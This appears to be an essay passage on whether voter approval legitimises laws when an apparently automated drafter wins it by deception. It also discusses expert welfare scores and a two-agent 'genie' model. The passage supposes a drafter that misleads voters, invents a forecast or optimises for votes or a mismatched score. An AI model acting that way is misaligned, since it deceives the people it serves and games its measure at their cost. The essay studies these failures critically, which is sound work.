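### Approval won by misleading people

If citizens' approval authorises a law, it matters how the drafter won that approval. The political theorist Glen Newey held that lying about the terms of an association prevents people from agreeing to them. Efthymiou (2019), in *Political Lying in Newey and Bellamy*, takes Newey's core view to be that rulers gain no authority from consent they obtain by deception. The deceived voter resembles a customer who pays for one product and receives a worse one. Newey did allow lies needed to carry out a policy citizens have approved, such as official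 secrecy. That exception would not cover a drafter that lies about the draft itself, because citizens would not know what they were approving.

Bellamy (2019), in *Lies, deception and democracy*, thinks Newey's argument goes too far, since no democratic process can plausibly produce everyone's consent to a policy. But he finds lies incompatible with democracy as a system of public equality. This seems the better ground for objecting to manipulation in citizen review, where up to half the voters may have rejected the law that binds them. Those voters never consented to the law, but they can reasonably object if the drafter manipulated their neighbours into outvoting them.

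*Political Deliberation under Conditions of Deception* (2016) starts from a similar point and argues that serious deception invalidates a public's deliberation just as it invalidates a person's, and that the Brexit referendum was flawed for this reason. Its conclusion is sweeping, but the legal remedy it proposes is restrained. By contrast, The Conversation's *All politicians must lie from time to time* points out that voters know campaigns are not dispassionate. Some of Donald Trump's supporters, for instance, never took the promise that Mexico would pay for a border wall literally. This is a fair defence of campaign speeches, but a weaker one of official summaries, which people read to find out what a law would do.

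An approval-seeking drafter raises a harder problem, because it may mislead people without lying. "Flexible scheduling of capital works" is accurate, but the drafter may have kept the phrase only because it won votes. Newey's principle, as Efthymiou states it, covers lying and deception, and it is unclear whether an unplanned omission counts as either. Medical consent is a more useful comparison, because a patient has not properly agreed to a serious risk if the surgeon forgot to mention it, even with no intent to deceive. The Swiss court similarly found a violation in the 2008 vote without ruling on anyone's motives. It also let the law stand, so a flaw in the approval does not necessarily void a law.

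Approval can therefore fail as evidence of benefit, as consent, or both. Suppose engineers honestly predict that the old mains will last another forty years, explain how unsure they are, and turn out to be wrong. The residents' approval was poor evidence that the policy would benefit them, but they knowingly took the risk. Now suppose a drafter wins support for a levee by inventing a flood forecast, and the levee later saves the town. The policy was good, but the residents never had a fair chance to decide on it. In the original water example, approval failed in both ways.

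The distinction matters when choosing remedies. Rating a law again after ten years improves the evidence about its benefits, but it can't give people the informed choice they lacked at the start. A city that measures only results might keep a drafter that deceives people into approving laws that benefit them. Full disclosure before the vote allows informed consent, though an informed public can still choose badly.

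### Expert measures of welfare

A city could stop rewarding approval and have experts score each policy's effect on people's health, incomes and safety. Maskin and Tirole's model gives this some support. In it, officials whom voters can't remove do best when the public knows little about the issue, research is expensive and results arrive slowly. All three conditions hold for water mains. But the argument also requires officials who probably share the public's interests, and an expert score meets that requirement only if it weights each effect about as residents would.

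Even a fairly small difference in weights can matter. Suppose residents care equally about pipe damage and strain on household budgets, but the experts' score gives pipe damage three times the weight of budget strain. A policy that reduces pipe damage by one unit and increases budget strain by two gains a point on the experts' score (3 − 2 = 1) but makes residents worse off by their own weights (1 − 2 = −1). A drafter searching for high expert scores would tend to find policies like this, just as one searching for votes tends to find policies with hidden costs.

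*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models this problem as a village with two AI agents. One seeks the villagers' approval, and the other audits each request for harm before granting, changing or refusing it. The audit guarantees that the second agent does no worse than doing nothing, but only as measured by the audit's own weights. If those weights differ too much from the community's values, the agent can reduce welfare. The audit can also miss harm that arrives after the period it covers. Once the audited agent has completely displaced its rival, the model does not allow a reversal, so the village is stuck with the audit's mistakes.

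The model is highly simplified. It assumes, for example, that villagers can eventually tell when an agent has failed them. Real cities can also replace their auditors. But the model shows why an audit needs outside challenge as much as a vote does.

Expert scoring also doesn't settle who should have the authority to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes critics' objection that knowing the right answer does not give experts the right to impose it. Maskin and Tirole also argue for limits, though for different reasons, concluding that officials whom voters can't remove should have less discretion than elected ones. For example, an independent engineer could publish the 900-euro repair estimate before the vote and leave residents free to choose the lower bill anyway.
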